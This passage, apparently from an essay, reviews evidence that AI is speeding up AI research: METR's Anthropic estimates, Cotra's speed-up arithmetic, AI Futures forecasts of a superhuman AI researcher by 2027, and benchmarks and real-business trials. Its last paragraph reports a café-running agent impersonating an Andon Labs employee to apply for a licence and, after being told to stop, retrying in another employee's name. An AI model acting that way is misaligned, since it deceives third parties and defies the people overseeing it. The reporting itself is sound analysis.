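According to Cotra, METR's tests included 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. A research team that can test the results could therefore get useful work from the agent on 14 of these tasks, while a company that needed it to work alone could trust it with only four.

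Reliability still affects research, because researchers can discard a failure only if they notice it. A bug that makes a bad method look good may mislead them for months. Failed experiments also use computation, which Wiblin thinks Anthropic sees as a much more important input to its research than staff. Reliability therefore affects how fast agents can advance research more than whether they can contribute.

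### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation by a METR team at Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

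The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

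A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI speeds up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much in three steps:

1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computation. If computation grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
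2. Better algorithms come from both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, its speed-up has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the speed-up has to be higher still, perhaps 10 times.

If algorithms and computation had each provided half of progress, algorithms would have to contribute three times as much to double the total while computation's contribution stayed the same. If algorithms had provided two-thirds, they would have to contribute 2.5 times as much.

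Cotra's final figure is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, but people often overestimate how much AI helps them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, while newer ones speed them up. METR can no longer measure the gain reliably with randomised trials, because some programmers refuse to take part or leave out tasks on which they expect AI to help, and many now run several agents at once.

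In October 2026, Google DeepMind, unlike Anthropic, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt, so most of the coding was assisted by AI rather than automated. The two companies may use agents or measure progress differently. METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, also suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may not be typical of the industry.

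In July, Wiblin suggested a simpler explanation for the first signs of acceleration at Anthropic. The company's scores jumped with Claude Mythos, which was much larger than its earlier models, and then seemed to return to their usual rate of growth. On this view, training a bigger model, which is a general method, caused a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit that explanation, but says the scores of Anthropic's newer, unreleased models rule it out.

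METR's estimate greatly changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the estimate implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. Several methods give similar dates:

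| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, limited to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These methods rely heavily on data from Anthropic, which makes the agreement less impressive. The group's forecasts have also moved both earlier and later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted fully automated programming three to five years later than the group's previous model had.

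### Could AI do the targeted work itself?

Lifland and colleagues also estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. That would leave very little time if people had to fix weaknesses one at a time, but AI systems that do research could speed up targeted work too.

Suppose an advance takes two years, with 60% of the time spent on research and 40% on waiting for computers or for real-world results. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the advance takes 2 × (0.06 + 0.4) years, or 11 months. The average wait for three separate advances then falls from 3.7 years to 1.7. In that case, the dispute over general and targeted methods would matter much less for forecasts, because general methods would have made targeted work much faster.

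AI already does some of this work. For example, GPT-5 wrote the recovery steps for *PALADIN*'s training examples. Finding a weakness and designing a good test for it are harder to automate, because no program can check whether a new test measures the right thing. Models have designed tests for METR, but its staff reportedly found none of them useful.

The wait may also be hard to shorten. Researchers have to wait six months to find out whether an agent still benefits from its experience after six months in a real office. They could use a simulated office instead, but they would need to know that the simulation was realistic enough.

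Cotra warns that the acceleration could build on itself, because better AI speeds up AI research. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Wiblin is less sure. Anthropic's research staff has grown from tens of people to thousands without radically speeding up progress, and computation will become scarcer as research labour becomes abundant. New discoveries also get harder to make, so some of the extra labour only maintains the old rate of progress.

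### What deployment shows so far

According to Wiblin, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised rate of 700% over roughly the first half of 2026. Customers clearly find AI useful, but this growth doesn't favour any of the three possibilities, because companies will pay for a good assistant long before it can work alone.

The difference between performance on well-defined tasks and on whole jobs is more informative. OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on specific computer tasks from 44 occupations. AI graders, which may be more generous than people, preferred a human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. AA-Briefcase gives agents about a month's work with thousands of messy files. Fable 5 was the best model on it, but fully completed a task only about 3% of the time.

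Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar divide within software. Agents can often complete huge programming projects when the results are easy to check and the agents can improve the program bit by bit. They do worse when a project depends on clever ideas or on understanding a complex system as a whole. This pattern best fits the view that general methods work where results can be checked and are weaker elsewhere.

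They don't show that progress on harder-to-check work has stopped. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending business, models' final balances rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year. The test's makers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Wiblin says no existing test can show whether the gap between well-defined and messy work is widening or closing.

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses. By July, an agent had run a café in Stockholm for two months. It hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and sold about $10,000 worth of coffee and pastries, but the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Another agent ran a shop in San Francisco, where the balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, largely because of high rent.

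Many cafés that people open also fail, so the losses alone don't prove that the agent was a bad manager. Its mistakes are stronger evidence. It sometimes forgot to order the day's food, and it bought 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to apply for an alcohol licence. When told to stop, it tried again in another employee's name.
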